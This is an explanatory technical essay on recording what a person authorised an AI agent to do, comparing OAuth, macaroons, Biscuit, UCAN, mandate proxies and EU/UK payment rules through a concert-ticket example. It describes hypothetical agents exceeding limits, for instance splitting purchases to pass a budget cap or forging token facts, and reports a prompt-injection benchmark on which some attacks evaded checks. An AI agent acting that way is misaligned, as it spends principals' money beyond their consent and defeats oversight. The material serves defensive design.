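# Recording what a person meant when delegating to an AI agent

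## What a record of delegated intent has to do

A record of delegated intent states what a person asked an AI agent to do, in a form that others can later compare with what the agent did. An AI agent here is software, usually built around a language model, that acts through other systems to do things like book travel, pay invoices, send messages and change files. Computer systems have long kept lists of what a program may access, but they had less need to record what the person wanted because the person was normally operating the program directly.

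A record of delegated intent involves a principal, an agent and a verifier. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The verifier is the party that must decide whether the principal authorised a particular action, such as a merchant about to accept an order, a bank about to release money, a server about to run a command, or an arbitrator reading the file months later. *Problem Statement* (Yossif, 2026), which supplies much of the vocabulary used here, restricts "principal" to natural persons, while *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) also counts organisations and authorised roles. The wider sense is more useful, since companies delegate too.

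At signing time, the principal approves a task and its limits. At action time, which may be minutes or weeks later, the agent acts under that approval without the principal present. The verifier can tell from the agent's valid credentials that somebody gave it authority at some point, but usually not whether that authority covers this purchase, at this price, from this seller. Yossif calls this a confused-deputy condition, after an old computer security term for a program that misuses authority it legitimately holds.

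Asking the principal again before each action would close the gap but defeat the purpose of delegating, since an agent can carry out thousands of actions and a person can sensibly review only a handful in a sitting. The limits the principal set at signing therefore have to be recorded in a form that a verifier can read when the agent acts. A signed record of this kind is called a mandate.

### Two concert tickets

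The running example comes from *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the manual for AP2, an open protocol that Google announced in September 2025 for purchases by agents. A person tells an agent to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage the moment they go on sale, and to spend no more than $1000.

The sentence has four visible parts: a trigger (the tickets go on sale), a quantity (two), a price limit ($1000) and a wish for close seats. The wish is a preference because it has no line between pass and fail. Row 5 is closer than row 12, but nobody has said which rows count as close.

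Some of what the person meant is not in the words of the instruction. "This concert" refers to a listing that the person presumably had on the screen, with a city and a date. The original wording includes "we're close to the main stage", so two people are going and will want to sit together, though this isn't stated. The instruction also leaves open whether booking fees count towards the $1000, though most people would assume they do.

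Suppose the principal has linked the agent to a ticket seller account and a payment card, and has allowed it to search, order and pay. The agent buys two seats at the back of the hall for $980. It has used only permissions it holds, the quantity is right and the price is under the limit, but the principal will be annoyed. Or the agent, again using only permissions it holds, buys two excellent seats for $700 on the second night of the run, when the principal meant the first.

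The wrong date is the easier mistake to prevent. If the record identifies the event precisely, a few lines of code will reject a ticket for any other night. Code can't rule out the seats at the back in the same way, because acceptable seating is a matter of judgment and the principal never gave an exact standard.

A third purchase has the opposite problem. The agent finds a pair in the front row for $1040, which breaks the limit, but the principal might have gladly paid the extra $40. How a verifier should treat this purchase depends on what kind of limit the $1000 was. Yossif distinguishes hard constraints, where a breach always puts the action outside the mandate, from escalating constraints, where crossing the limit is not a breach but returns the decision to the principal. If the $1000 is a hard constraint, the agent can't buy the front-row pair, whereas if it is an escalating one, the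 agent messages the principal to ask about the extra $40.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, show both kinds of response in a business setting. An agent has to rebook an employee's flight because a meeting has moved. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must refer a larger increase or an international itinerary to a human. In their scheme the agent acts freely within such limits, asks at their edge, and escalates or abstains beyond them.

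Deciding what the agent must escalate involves a tradeoff. If it escalates almost nothing, the hard limits are the only protection, but if it escalates nearly everything, the principal is back to approving each step.

### What a permission leaves out

Most agents that use online services today do so with the kind of credentials that *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) standardised. OAuth lets an application use part of someone's account without learning their password. In Hardt's example, a person wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in to a server that the photo site trusts. Once she approves the request, the server gives the printing service an access token, a string that stands for a limited permission. The printing service uses the token to get the photos.

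The limits take the form of a scope, which is a list of words separated by spaces. The server that issues the token defines the words, and each one adds more access. A ticket seller might define `events.read` and `orders.create`, and an agent holding both could look up concerts and place orders. A plain scope like this names kinds of operation but not the reasons for them. `orders.create` would permit the agent to buy the $980 pair at the back, the pair for the wrong night or the pair the principal wanted, because each purchase is an order.

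*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, points out that an OAuth scope is too coarse for payments because it cannot express a request to transfer 45 euros to Merchant A. The extension adds a field called `authorization_details`, which holds structured data. In its worked example, the field describes a credit transfer of EUR 123.50 to a named creditor, with the creditor's account number and a payment reference. The authorization server shows these details to the user and asks for consent, then enforces them together with the bank's payment interface.

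A ticket seller could use the same extension. It might define something like this (the field names are invented for illustration):

```
{
  "type": "ticket_purchase",
  "event": "hall-17-2026-12-12",
  "quantity": 2,
  "max_total": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "1000.00"}
}
```

That would stop the purchase for the wrong night. It is a large improvement on a scope, and Yossif's criticism of OAuth, which is about scopes, applies much less to it. It still lacks three things.

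The seats are one example. The seller could add a field for seating blocks, but someone would then have to decide which blocks count as close, because the principal never did.

The terms in a record also need a common meaning. Under RFC 9396, the authorization server controls how to interpret each type and its fields, so `max_total` might include fees at one seller and exclude them at another. RFC 9396 states that there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests and tell which asks for more. In one of its examples, a grant of `write` access covers a later request for `read`, but only because that particular interface treats write access as including read access. The server must refuse any type or field it does not recognise, which is a sensible default when the meaning of a term is uncertain.

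The last is the task itself. To buy the concert tickets, an agent may need one token from the seller and another from a payment provider, and neither token has to refer to the other or to the concert. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) describes an agent's authority under OAuth as a collection of separately obtained tokens with no shared boundary, and proposes tying them together with an approved record of the task. It can also be hard to request the right permissions at the outset because, as *Authorization use cases* (Chen, 2026) points out, the permissions a task requires may only emerge as the agent works. The list of permissions may then keep growing without showing what they are for, which makes it a poor substitute for a statement of the task.

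### What a hash and a signature prove

Every form of record relies on two tools from cryptography, and it helps to be exact about what each one establishes.

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string. The same document always produces the same string, and changing a single character produces a different one. For the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second document with the same string. If a record contains the hash of an order, anyone who later holds the order can recompute the hash to check whether it is the same order, but they can't tell from the hash who wrote it.

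A digital signature supplies that. The signer has two linked keys, one secret and one public. Software uses the secret key to compute a signature over a document. Anyone with the public key can then verify that whoever controlled the secret key signed the document and that the text has not changed since.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* combines the two. The merchant signs the order, the agent signs an approval containing the order's hash, and the principal has already signed both the limits and the agent's public key. A verifier can therefore trace a purchase back to the principal, even if the principal was absent when it happened.

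The chain cannot show that the person read the text, understood it or wanted exactly what it describes. If the agent wrote down the wrong night and the principal approved it without looking, every signature and hash will still check out. A signature also stays valid when circumstances change. Yossif lists four ways to abuse a mandate, which are to forge one, widen its limits after signing, substitute another, or replay an old one that the principal has since had reason to withdraw. Checking the signature catches a forgery or an altered limit. It does not catch replay, because a copy of a genuine mandate carries the same valid signature. Stopping replay takes an expiry date or some record that the agent has already used the mandate. A signature check may also miss substitution, because the attacker may use a real mandate that the principal signed for a different task.

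An ordinary activity log is weaker evidence than any of this because the system that carried out the action writes the log afterward. An outsider who doubts the system has no more reason to trust its log, and an entry made after the purchase cannot prevent it.

### Six requirements

Yossif turns these observations into a list of properties that any solution should have. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. It is an individual submission from July 2026 that defines no protocol and expires on 23 January 2027. No working group has adopted it, so its requirements have no official weight. According to minutes published by the IETF (2026), a participant in a June meeting of its OAuth working group reported 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months and called the number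 overwhelming. The group's charter, *Web Authorization Protocol*, now includes authorization for automated agents that act for users. Yossif's requirements are still worth setting out because they are short and strict, and because it is easy to test a design against them.

1. A solution must bind the details of the action cryptographically to the limits that the principal signed. Binding only the kind of action, or some of its details, is not enough. For the tickets, the event, the number and the price all have to be covered.
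2. Someone other than the agent must be able to decide whether the action falls within the limits, without consulting the agent, and the same action and mandate must yield the same verdict at any verifier.
3. The check must fail closed. If the action breaks a hard constraint, or nobody can establish that it falls within the mandate, the verifier must treat it as unauthorised.
4. The check must leave evidence behind. An outsider who holds only that evidence and the mandate must be able to confirm the result, and must not have to take the word of the system that carried out the action.
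5. The method must not depend on one transport, one agent framework or one data format. Yossif's complaint about payment mandates such as AP2's is that they deal in amounts, payees and payment instruments, and have no terms for a data export, a change of configuration or a clinical action.
6. A solution should be able to send a particular action back to the principal when it crosses an escalating constraint, without asking for approval of every action. This is the only item that Yossif words as "should" and not "must".

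The second requirement matters most. Limits must be machine-checkable, meaning that ordinary code gives the same answer no matter who runs it. A price limit can meet that standard if the record says how to count the fees. "Close to the main stage" cannot, because two ticket sellers might draw the line at different rows, and a language model asked to judge might draw it differently on two occasions.

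The second and third requirements together make the wish about seats hard to handle. If the mandate includes the wish as a limit, no verifier can establish that a purchase satisfies it, so every purchase fails and the principal gets no tickets. If whoever drafts the mandate leaves the wish out, the pair at the back of the hall meets all six requirements. The remaining option is to replace the wish with something checkable, such as a list of seating blocks. This works as long as the list is good, though it will still admit a seat behind a pillar in block A and reject a good one at the edge of block D.

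There is also a gap in the other direction. Suppose the agent buys one ticket for $600 and then, in a separate order, an identical one for $600. Each order is under $1000, but together they total $1200. A verifier can catch this only if it has a record of the first order, yet the second requirement, taken literally, makes the verdict depend only on the action and the mandate. Armesto and Kolb point out that individually authorised steps can be jointly forbidden, and they add a condition on the whole sequence that covers matters such as cumulative risk. Yossif's list has no such condition. A workable reading would include earlier purchases in what every verifier must be given, which means somebody has to keep that history and share it.

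### Three forms of record

A record of delegated intent can take one of three forms. The first is plain-language text that the principal signs, such as the ticket instruction word for word. The second is a set of structured constraints with named fields and fixed values, like the ticket object above. The third is a mandate that contains both. An earlier version of AP2, for instance, put product categories and an expiry time beside the agent's plain-language restatement of the request.

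The forms trade off machine-checkability against expressiveness, which is how much of what the principal wanted a record can hold. Plain text can hold nearly all of it, including the seats, the reason for the trip and the friend who uses a wheelchair, but ordinary code can check almost none of that. Structured constraints can be checked with the same result by every verifier, but they cover only the few things for which someone has defined a field.

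Armesto and Kolb favor structured records. They argue that free-form prompts are too unstable to carry authority, and suggest measuring the problem by rewording an instruction without changing its meaning and seeing how much the set of permitted actions changes. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it leaves open how large that change would be in practice. Their better argument, though a modest one, is that structure makes omissions visible. If the seating field in a structured record is empty, anyone can see that, and the agent can ask about it before the sale opens. In a paragraph of text the same omission is easy to miss, and the model will fill it with a guess without saying so.

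But a structured record can also hide omissions. If the form has no seating field, nothing on it shows that the seating request is missing. The principal who signs it sees the correct event, quantity and price, and may well assume that the agent still remembers what they said about the stage.

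## Constraints carried in tokens

A structured record can be part of the credential itself, so the agent cannot present its permission without also presenting the limits on it. Security engineers developed ways to do this years before AI agents needed them. The designs below all allow attenuation, which means that any holder of the credential can add limits to it, and no later recipient can remove them.

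### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential meant to be as lightweight as a web cookie and to let a holder restrict it before passing it on. A macaroon is a short list of text lines followed by a tag that protects the list against tampering. The first line identifies the macaroon. Each later line is a caveat, a condition a request must meet before the service accepts it.

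The tag comes from HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key as well as a text. Nobody can compute the right tag for a text without the key, and the tag does not reveal the key. The service that will receive the agent's requests keeps a root key K to itself. To issue a macaroon, it picks a random identifier and computes

```
t0 = HMAC(K, id)
```

The service gives the holder `id` and `t0`. To add a caveat, the holder uses the current tag as the key for the next one:

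```
t1 = HMAC(t0, caveat 1)
t2 = HMAC(t1, caveat 2)
...
ti = HMAC(t(i-1), caveat i)
```

Only the last tag stays in the macaroon. (This is slightly simplified, since the full scheme hashes a second field along with each caveat. For ordinary conditions that field is zero.)

The holder has the last tag, which is all they need to add a caveat without contacting the service. To remove the last caveat, they would need the tag before it, which they could recover only by running HMAC backward. The service knows K, so it can recompute the whole chain and compare the result with the tag it received. If anyone has altered, dropped or reordered a caveat, the two will differ.

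Anyone who held a macaroon before a caveat was added still has the earlier tag and can use the macaroon without that caveat. If the principal's software adds the limits and gives the agent only the restricted copy, the limits bind the agent. If the agent receives the broad macaroon with an instruction to restrict it, the limits bind only the parties to whom the agent passes the restricted copy.

### The ticket limits as caveats

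Suppose the principal's payment provider issues macaroons for charges to the principal's card. An app on the principal's phone holds one without caveats and adds three before giving a copy to the agent (the syntax is invented for illustration):

```
id: 7c41e0
payee == hall-17-box-office
total_usd <= 1000.00
time < 2026-12-12T18:00Z
tag: t3
```

The agent finds two seats for $700 and sends the provider a payment request with the macaroon. The provider looks up the root key for `7c41e0`, computes `t0` to `t3`, and confirms that `t3` matches the tag the agent sent. Then it checks the request against each caveat. The payee is the box office, $700 is under the limit, and the deadline has not passed, so the provider pays.

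For the front-row pair at $1040, the tag still matches because nobody has changed the macaroon, but the provider refuses because the second caveat is false. If the agent deleted the line with the price limit and sent the rest with `t3`, the provider would compute a different tag for the two remaining caveats and refuse again. To produce a valid tag for the shorter list, the agent would need `t1`, which never left the phone.

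The $980 pair of tickets at the back of the hall passes, and so does the $700 pair for the wrong night. The payment provider handles payees and amounts and has no information about concert dates.

Birgisson and colleagues' main innovation, the third-party caveat, can help with the date. It makes the payment conditional on confirmation from someone else, in this case the ticket seller. The phone adds a caveat requiring the seller to confirm that the order is for two seats on 12 December. To add it, the phone picks a fresh random key and encrypts two copies. It encrypts one with the macaroon's current tag, which the payment provider can recompute to decrypt that copy. The seller can decrypt the other, which the phone bundles with the condition.

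When the agent places the order, it passes the seller's copy along. The seller decrypts it and compares the condition with the order. If they match, the seller uses the fresh key as the root key of its own macaroon, called a discharge, perhaps with a caveat that it expires in five minutes. Before sending both macaroons to the payment provider, the agent's software hashes their tags together so that a dishonest service that receives the discharge cannot reuse it elsewhere. The provider unlocks its copy of the fresh key and verifies the discharge. It doesn't need to understand the condition about the concert or have any relationship with the seller.

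The confirmation can also come from the principal, since Birgisson and colleagues point out that a mobile app or a hardware token can hold the key for a discharge. A basic macaroon requires every caveat to be true, so every limit is a hard constraint. Birgisson and colleagues also sketch an extension that lets designers join caveats with "or". A macaroon could then require either a total of at most $1000 or a discharge from the principal's phone, which makes the $1000 limit an escalating constraint.

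The main weakness of the design is that only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires the root key. Anyone with that key can also make any macaroon. An arbitrator settling a dispute about the tickets would have to ask the payment provider for the key, and even then the macaroon would prove little, since the provider could have written the caveats itself. Macaroons therefore fail Yossif's requirement that an outsider be able to confirm the result from the evidence alone.

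Birgisson and colleagues accepted this in exchange for speed. On their server, computing an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while making a signature with RSA, a common public-key method, took 458 and verifying one took 27. The saving matters to a site that checks a credential for every image it serves, but it's negligible for a purchase of concert tickets.

### Biscuit and UCAN

Biscuit replaces HMAC with public-key signatures. The Eclipse Foundation's *Biscuit authentication and authorization token*, the documentation of the reference library, describes the token as a list of blocks. The issuer signs the first block with its root secret key. Each signature covers its block's contents and a new public key, and the token carries the secret key that matches the newest public key. The token's holder can use that secret key to sign another block, then replace it with a new one and destroy the old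 one. An arbitrator who knows the issuer's root public key can verify the whole chain but cannot forge one.

Biscuit also fixes the language of the limits. A macaroon caveat is just text, and each service decides what the text means. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), written by the company behind the format, complains that every adopter has to design its own way to encode and test caveats. Biscuit uses a version of Datalog, a logic language made up of facts and of rules that derive further facts. The ticket limits would look like this:

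```
check if payee("hall-17-box-office");
check if total_cents($t), $t <= 100000;
check if time($now), $now < 2026-12-12T18:00:00Z;
```

The price is in cents because Biscuit has integers but no decimals. The payment provider supplies facts about the request, such as `total_cents(70000)`, and a check succeeds if there are facts that satisfy it. The check fails for the front-row pair because its total, 104000, is over the limit. It also fails if the provider leaves out the total.

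An agent might try to pass a check by adding a block with a false fact, `total_cents(500)`. The Biscuit specification by default lets a check use facts only from its own block, the first block and the verifier, so a fact in a later block can't satisfy an earlier check. Datalog doesn't specify whether `total_cents` includes booking fees, so two verifiers may still supply different numbers.

Macaroons and Biscuits are bearer tokens, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it. UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Network) instead ties each grant to a recipient. Zelenka, one of the format's designers, describes the idea as "sharing authority without sharing keys". A UCAN delegation is a signed statement that identifies the party granting the authority, the party receiving it and the owner of the resource by their public keys. It states a command, a policy and usually an expiry time. To act, the recipient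 signs a request, called an invocation, with its own secret key, so a thief cannot use a copy of the delegation without that key.

The UCAN delegation specification requires that the policy constrain the arguments of the eventual invocation. For the tickets, the command and policy might be:

```
"cmd": "/payment/create",
"pol": [
  ["==", ".payee", "hall-17-box-office"],
  ["<=", ".total_cents", 100000]
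]
```

The command is a path, and a grant covers everything beneath it. A delegation for `/payment` would cover any payment command the provider later adds under that path. For policies, UCAN's implementation guide lists comparisons, pattern matching, "and", "or" and "not", and tests on all or any items in a list. To restrict a grant further, the recipient signs a new delegation to the next party, and the verifier follows the chain back to the owner. The format was not yet final at the start of 2025, when pkg.go.dev's *delegation* (2025), the reference page for a Go implementation, gave its version as 1.0.0-rc.1, a release candidate.

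All three designs rely mainly on expiry to end a grant, and withdrawing one early takes more work. A service can keep a list of cancelled macaroons, or add a third-party caveat that requires fresh confirmation from a revocation service. The Biscuit library leaves revocation to its users, but each block's signature serves as an identifier that a verifier can look up in a list. Restricted copies still contain the earlier blocks, so cancelling one block also cancels every copy made from it. UCAN's revocation specification defines a way to revoke a delegation, but recommends relying first on short expiry times and narrow grants, because revocation cannot undo completed actions such as sending an email.

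| | Who can verify | Offline use | Constraint language | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Only the service that issued it | Holder can add limits offline; third-party caveats need a discharge | Any text that the service knows how to test | Expiry, a list at the service, or a required discharge |
| Biscuit | Anyone with the issuer's root public key | Holder can add limits and verifier can check them offline | Datalog checks over facts | Expiry, or a list of block identifiers that the verifier must obtain |
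| UCAN | Anyone with the signers' public keys | Holder can delegate and verifier can check the chain offline | Comparisons and logic over the arguments of the request | Expiry, or a revocation that must reach the verifier |

An offline verifier can also accept a token after the principal has withdrawn it. If the principal cancels the ticket purchase at noon, a seller that last updated its revocation list at ten will still accept the token.

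### Why designers keep the languages weak

Biscuit's language is fairly powerful, with regular expressions, arithmetic and rules that derive new facts. Two recent designs for AI agents deliberately offer less. Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, proposes four types of constraint for agents that work across organisations: numeric limits, time windows, lists of allowed or denied values, and simple text patterns. Madhira gives up expressiveness so that independent receivers will reach the same decision from the same credential and request. Madhira excludes regular expressions because programming languages interpret them differently and some patterns take extremely long to evaluate. A receiver must refuse a request if it does not recognise a constraint's type or if the request lacks a field the constraint needs.

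Weak languages also make grants easy to compare. RFC 9396 has no standard way to do this. Madhira attaches a comparison rule to each type, so ordinary code can check that a limit of $800 is narrower than one of $1000, or that a list of two sellers is narrower than a list of three that includes them. No general procedure can do this for arbitrary programs. Macaroons and Biscuit avoid the problem because each new condition applies in addition to the old ones, but a person reading a long token has to work out what the conditions together still allow.

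*Mandato* (Racioppi, August 2026) applies the same restraint to tool use. Mandato is a proxy between an agent and the tools it reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside software. The principal signs a mandate made up of grants. Each grant names a tool, limits its arguments, assigns an oversight class and may set a quota, such as a cap on total payments over the mandate's life.

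The limits on arguments can only test for equality, membership of a list, a numeric range, the opening characters of an identifier, or whether a field is present or absent. Racioppi wants anyone to be able to explain a decision in one line per condition, and worries that a richer language would turn the policy into a program that nobody can audit. No language model is involved in the decision. AP2 similarly has a set of constraint types for purchases.

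The oversight class determines how the proxy handles a call that fits the grant. The proxy lets the call through under `auto`, holds it until a human approves under `confirm`, and refuses it but records the attempt under `forbid`. It also refuses any call that no grant covers. For the ticket purchase, the principal could sign an `auto` grant for payments up to $1000 and a `confirm` grant for payments above $1000 and up to $1100. The $700 pair would go through. The $1040 pair would wait while the principal looked at the proposed payment beside the clause that held it up. The proxy would refuse a $1300 pair because neither grant covers it.

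The drafter has to avoid overlapping grants, though. Under Racioppi's decision rule, the proxy permits a call if any matching grant is `auto`, so a broad `auto` grant would override a `confirm` grant for the same call, and even a `forbid` grant, which many readers would expect to take precedence.

A mandate can also state its purpose in words. The proxy copies the statement into every log entry but doesn't check calls against it. The statement could include the wish for seats close to the stage. This wouldn't stop the agent from buying seats at the back, but it would help someone reviewing the purchase later.

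Racioppi reports no measurements. Mandato is still being built, and the paper sets out tests for it. For `auto` calls, the target is for the proxy to add a delay of at most 5% of a typical tool's running time in 95% of cases. The most interesting planned measurement is the share of pilot customers' authorization needs that the closed language can express. Until someone measures that, the belief that so few kinds of condition are enough rests on the judgment of the language's designers.

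### Declared intent as a further limit

A token of this kind tests one request at a time. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, August 2026) instead keeps a signed record of a whole session, stored on infrastructure that the agent can't modify. The record contains the agent's permission, which lists the resources and types of action it may use, and a declaration of intent. Whoever starts the session writes the declaration in advance. It states the objective in one sentence and lists the resources and types of action the task needs, along with any explicit prohibitions.

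Muruaga argues that declared intent can only narrow a permission and never widen it. Before the session starts, the infrastructure confirms that the permission covers every resource and action type in the declaration. The permission therefore allows any action that fits the declaration, but it may also cover resources and actions that the declaration leaves out.

The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the definitions. It assumes that the infrastructure carries out the comparison correctly and assigns each tool to the right action type, and that the agent cannot edit the declaration afterward. Like a signature, it does not protect against a mistake in what the principal approved.

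Muruaga's own system also contains an exception to the claim that intent only narrows permissions. A permission can ban certain pairs of action types within a session, such as reading confidential files and sending external email, because an agent allowed to do both could leak the files. If the declaration explicitly authorizes both types, it lifts the ban. The claim therefore holds for individual resources and action types, but not for combinations of action types.

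Muruaga tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. To simulate an agent under an attacker's full control, Muruaga inserted the malicious tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, across 609 pairings of task and attack. Checking actions against declared intent cut the success rate from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulative ones, such as adding false calendar events. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the legitimate task.

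The full set of checks also reduced the share of users' tasks that agents completed. In separate runs over 949 pairings, that share fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

A declaration that permits purchases from the box office would also permit buying tickets for the wrong night, because that is the same type of action as buying them for the right one. Muruaga leaves checking individual arguments to other tools, so caveats on the event and the price would have to do that.

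### Limits that need a running total

If the verifier works offline, none of the tokens described above stops the agent that buys one $600 ticket and then another, however rich the constraint language. The Biscuit documentation includes a sample check that requires a credit balance above zero, but the verifier has to supply the balance. In Madhira's example, an agent may place orders of up to $2,000 each and no more than $50,000 in a week, but the proposal leaves enforcing such totals to optional extensions.

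With a macaroon, keeping count is fairly easy because the payment provider that issued it is also the only party that can accept it, and so receives every request. Biscuit and UCAN tokens are better evidence because anyone can verify them, but two sellers checking the same token offline could each approve a $600 purchase and together exceed a $1000 budget. The principal could require a discharge from a single counting service for every purchase, but sellers could then no longer approve purchases offline. The principal could instead split the budget in advance into two single-use $500 tokens. The agent could then never spend more than $1000, but it couldn't buy a $600 ticket and a $400 one, and each seller would have to remember which tokens it had already accepted.

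Mandato tracks quotas, and Muruaga's system tracks budgets, in infrastructure that the agent can't change. Muruaga's system caps the number of irreversible actions but doesn't cap money directly. In one test, it blocked a third transfer when the limit was two. The infrastructure must update the count before each action, and a sub-agent must start from what its parent has already used. Muruaga proves that a sub-agent never has more budget left than its parent, but the proof covers only a single chain of delegation. Two sub-agents working in parallel might each use up the whole remaining budget unless they share a counter. Racioppi lists the interaction between quotas and delegation as an open design question.

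Even a single counter can fail to enforce a limit. Under Racioppi's rule, a grant applies until its quota is exhausted. After one $600 ticket, $400 of the quota remains, so the second ticket would pass unless the proxy adds the pending payment before comparing the total with the quota. Muruaga's counts cover only one session, and in one test an attack split between two sessions succeeded.

### What the verifier can observe

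A caveat is useful only if the verifier can check the condition for itself. If the seller makes a single charge, the payment provider knows the final amount, so booking fees count toward the $1000 limit without anyone having to define them. If the seller bills the fee separately, enforcing the limit again requires a running total. The ticket seller knows the night and the row but not what the agent has spent elsewhere.

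In UCAN, a policy's price limit applies to the number that the agent writes in its own request, so it protects the principal only if the provider charges exactly that amount.

Neither the provider nor the seller records whether row 9 is close to the stage, but the seller can check a ticket against a list of seating blocks that the principal or a language model has drawn up. If a caveat read `close_to_stage == true`, the agent would supply the value itself, so any purchase would pass if the agent wrote "true".

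## Payment consents tied to an amount, a payee or a limit

European payment law builds consent around the amount of a payment and the account that will receive it, both of which the bank knows when it carries out the payment. Banks have applied these rules to ordinary purchases and bills for years, so the rules are a good test of how much a mandate with only a few limits can achieve.

### Dynamic linking

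The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) dates from 2015, and UK law still follows its main rules. Article 97 requires a bank to apply strong customer authentication when a customer starts an electronic payment. The bank must check at least two of something the customer knows (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For remote payments, which include online purchases, the bank must also use dynamic linking, which ties the authentication to a specific amount and payee. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the details and gives the higher risk of fraud in remote payments as the reason for dynamic linking.

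Article 5, in the regulation's chapter on *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, has four requirements:

1. The payer must know the amount and the payee.
2. The authentication code must be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
3. The bank may accept only a code that matches the original amount and payee.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

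The regulation does not prescribe a technology for the code. A bank could, for example, use HMAC, the keyed hash that macaroons use, to compute it from the amount, the payee's account number and a one-time number. Only the bank and the customer's phone would hold the key. If a customer approves €700 to a ticket seller and malware then changes the account number, the bank recomputes the code for the payment it received, gets a different result and refuses the payment.

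Companies often approve many payments together. The European Banking Authority (EBA) cites a rule that the code for such a batch must be specific to the total amount and to the payees. Read literally, this would let malware shift €500 from one supplier's payment to another's, because neither the total nor the list of payees would change. To catch that, a bank would have to tie the code to each payment's amount as well.

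For a single payment, a valid code is good evidence that someone with the customer's phone, and either their password or fingerprint, approved paying this amount to this account. The code doesn't cover what the money buys, so a payment for tickets for the wrong night can still go through, as it did with the macaroon.

The code also leaves out the reason for the payment. Someone who sends money to a stranger posing as a relative sees the correct amount and the stranger's account, and approves both. The law generally treats that payment as authorised, although the payer would not have made it knowing the truth (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

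The larger difficulty for an agent is timing, because nobody can bind a code to the price of concert tickets before the agent has found them. Strict dynamic linking therefore requires the principal to approve every purchase, which suits the front-row pair at $1040 but not an agent that is meant to buy on its own.

### The successor rules, and payments by agents

A new Payment Services Regulation is close to replacing most of these rules. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and Parliament has scheduled its final vote for 14 December. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which will be autumn 2028 at the earliest.

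It keeps dynamic linking. The agreed text, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still requires authentication that links a remote payment to a specific amount and payee. But a new Article 85a allows one or more later transfers without fresh authentication if four conditions hold:

- The payee requests the transfer, and the payer's bank then makes it.
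- The payer and payee have an agreement that sets out the frequency and amounts, including when the amounts can vary.
- The payer has agreed that the bank will make transfers in line with that agreement, and authenticated when setting it up.
- The payer doesn't have to do anything further to start each transfer.

This would suit a subscription with a changing price, but not an agent choosing among sellers, because the principal has no agreement with a seller the agent hasn't found yet.

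Article 51 gives customers a less precise control. They will be able to set a maximum per transaction or per period for each payment method, and the bank may not change it on its own. If a customer raises a limit by app or phone, the new limit takes effect after a delay, four hours by default. The delay gives a deceived customer time to reconsider, and it would also slow an attacker who had taken control of an agent. But if the $1000 limit were set this way and the front-row seats sold out within minutes, the principal would be unable to raise it in time to buy them.

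How these rules treat an agent's mistakes is less settled. Under PSD2 a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it, but according to the law firm Ashurst, the directive doesn't prescribe how they must consent. Another firm, Freshfields (2026), wrote in May that there was no guidance on liability when an agent exceeds a customer's preset spending limit. It suggested that the treatment of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster persuades someone to send money, might show by analogy how regulators would approach the problem.

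Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order. Nobody reviews the individual payments. The firm argues that the instruction has therefore become an ongoing mandate, and that payment companies need a better account of what counts as consent to it.

According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), US law on consumer transfers presumes that a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to pay, even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. A limit given only to the agent would therefore do little to help the consumer recover the money. A bank or seller would need to enforce the limit before the payment.

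### Variable recurring payments

In the UK, a customer can consent to variable recurring payments (VRPs), which can be made in the customer's absence within limits the bank enforces. The customer gives one long-lived consent to a payment initiation provider, a regulated firm that sends payment orders to the customer's bank. The provider can then make a series of payments whose dates and amounts are not fixed in advance.

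OBIE's *Variable Recurring Payments (VRPs)*, a 2021 paper from the Open Banking Implementation Entity, which wrote the UK standard, lists the fields a consent may contain. For an electricity bill, they might look like this (the layout is simplified):

```
payee:            Northside Energy
payee account:    sort code and account number
max per payment:  £200
max per period:   £500 per calendar month
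expires:          30 June 2027
reference:        household electricity
```

The customer authenticates once at the bank, and that authentication covers the limits. The bank checks each later payment from the provider against these limits and must reject any payment that would exceed one. Its error message must identify the limit and the reason, so the provider's software can tell whether the payment was too large or the month's budget has run out.

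UK payment law requires explicit consent to each payment, which is awkward when the amounts are not known in advance. OBIE therefore treats the customer as having consented to every payment within the limits if the payee is fixed, the number or frequency of payments is fixed or capped, and their value has clear bounds. The law also forbids providers from changing the amount the payer agreed to, and OBIE reads "amount" as the cap. Each payment still needs an exemption from strong authentication, and OBIE expects banks to rely mostly on the one for payees the customer has marked as trusted.

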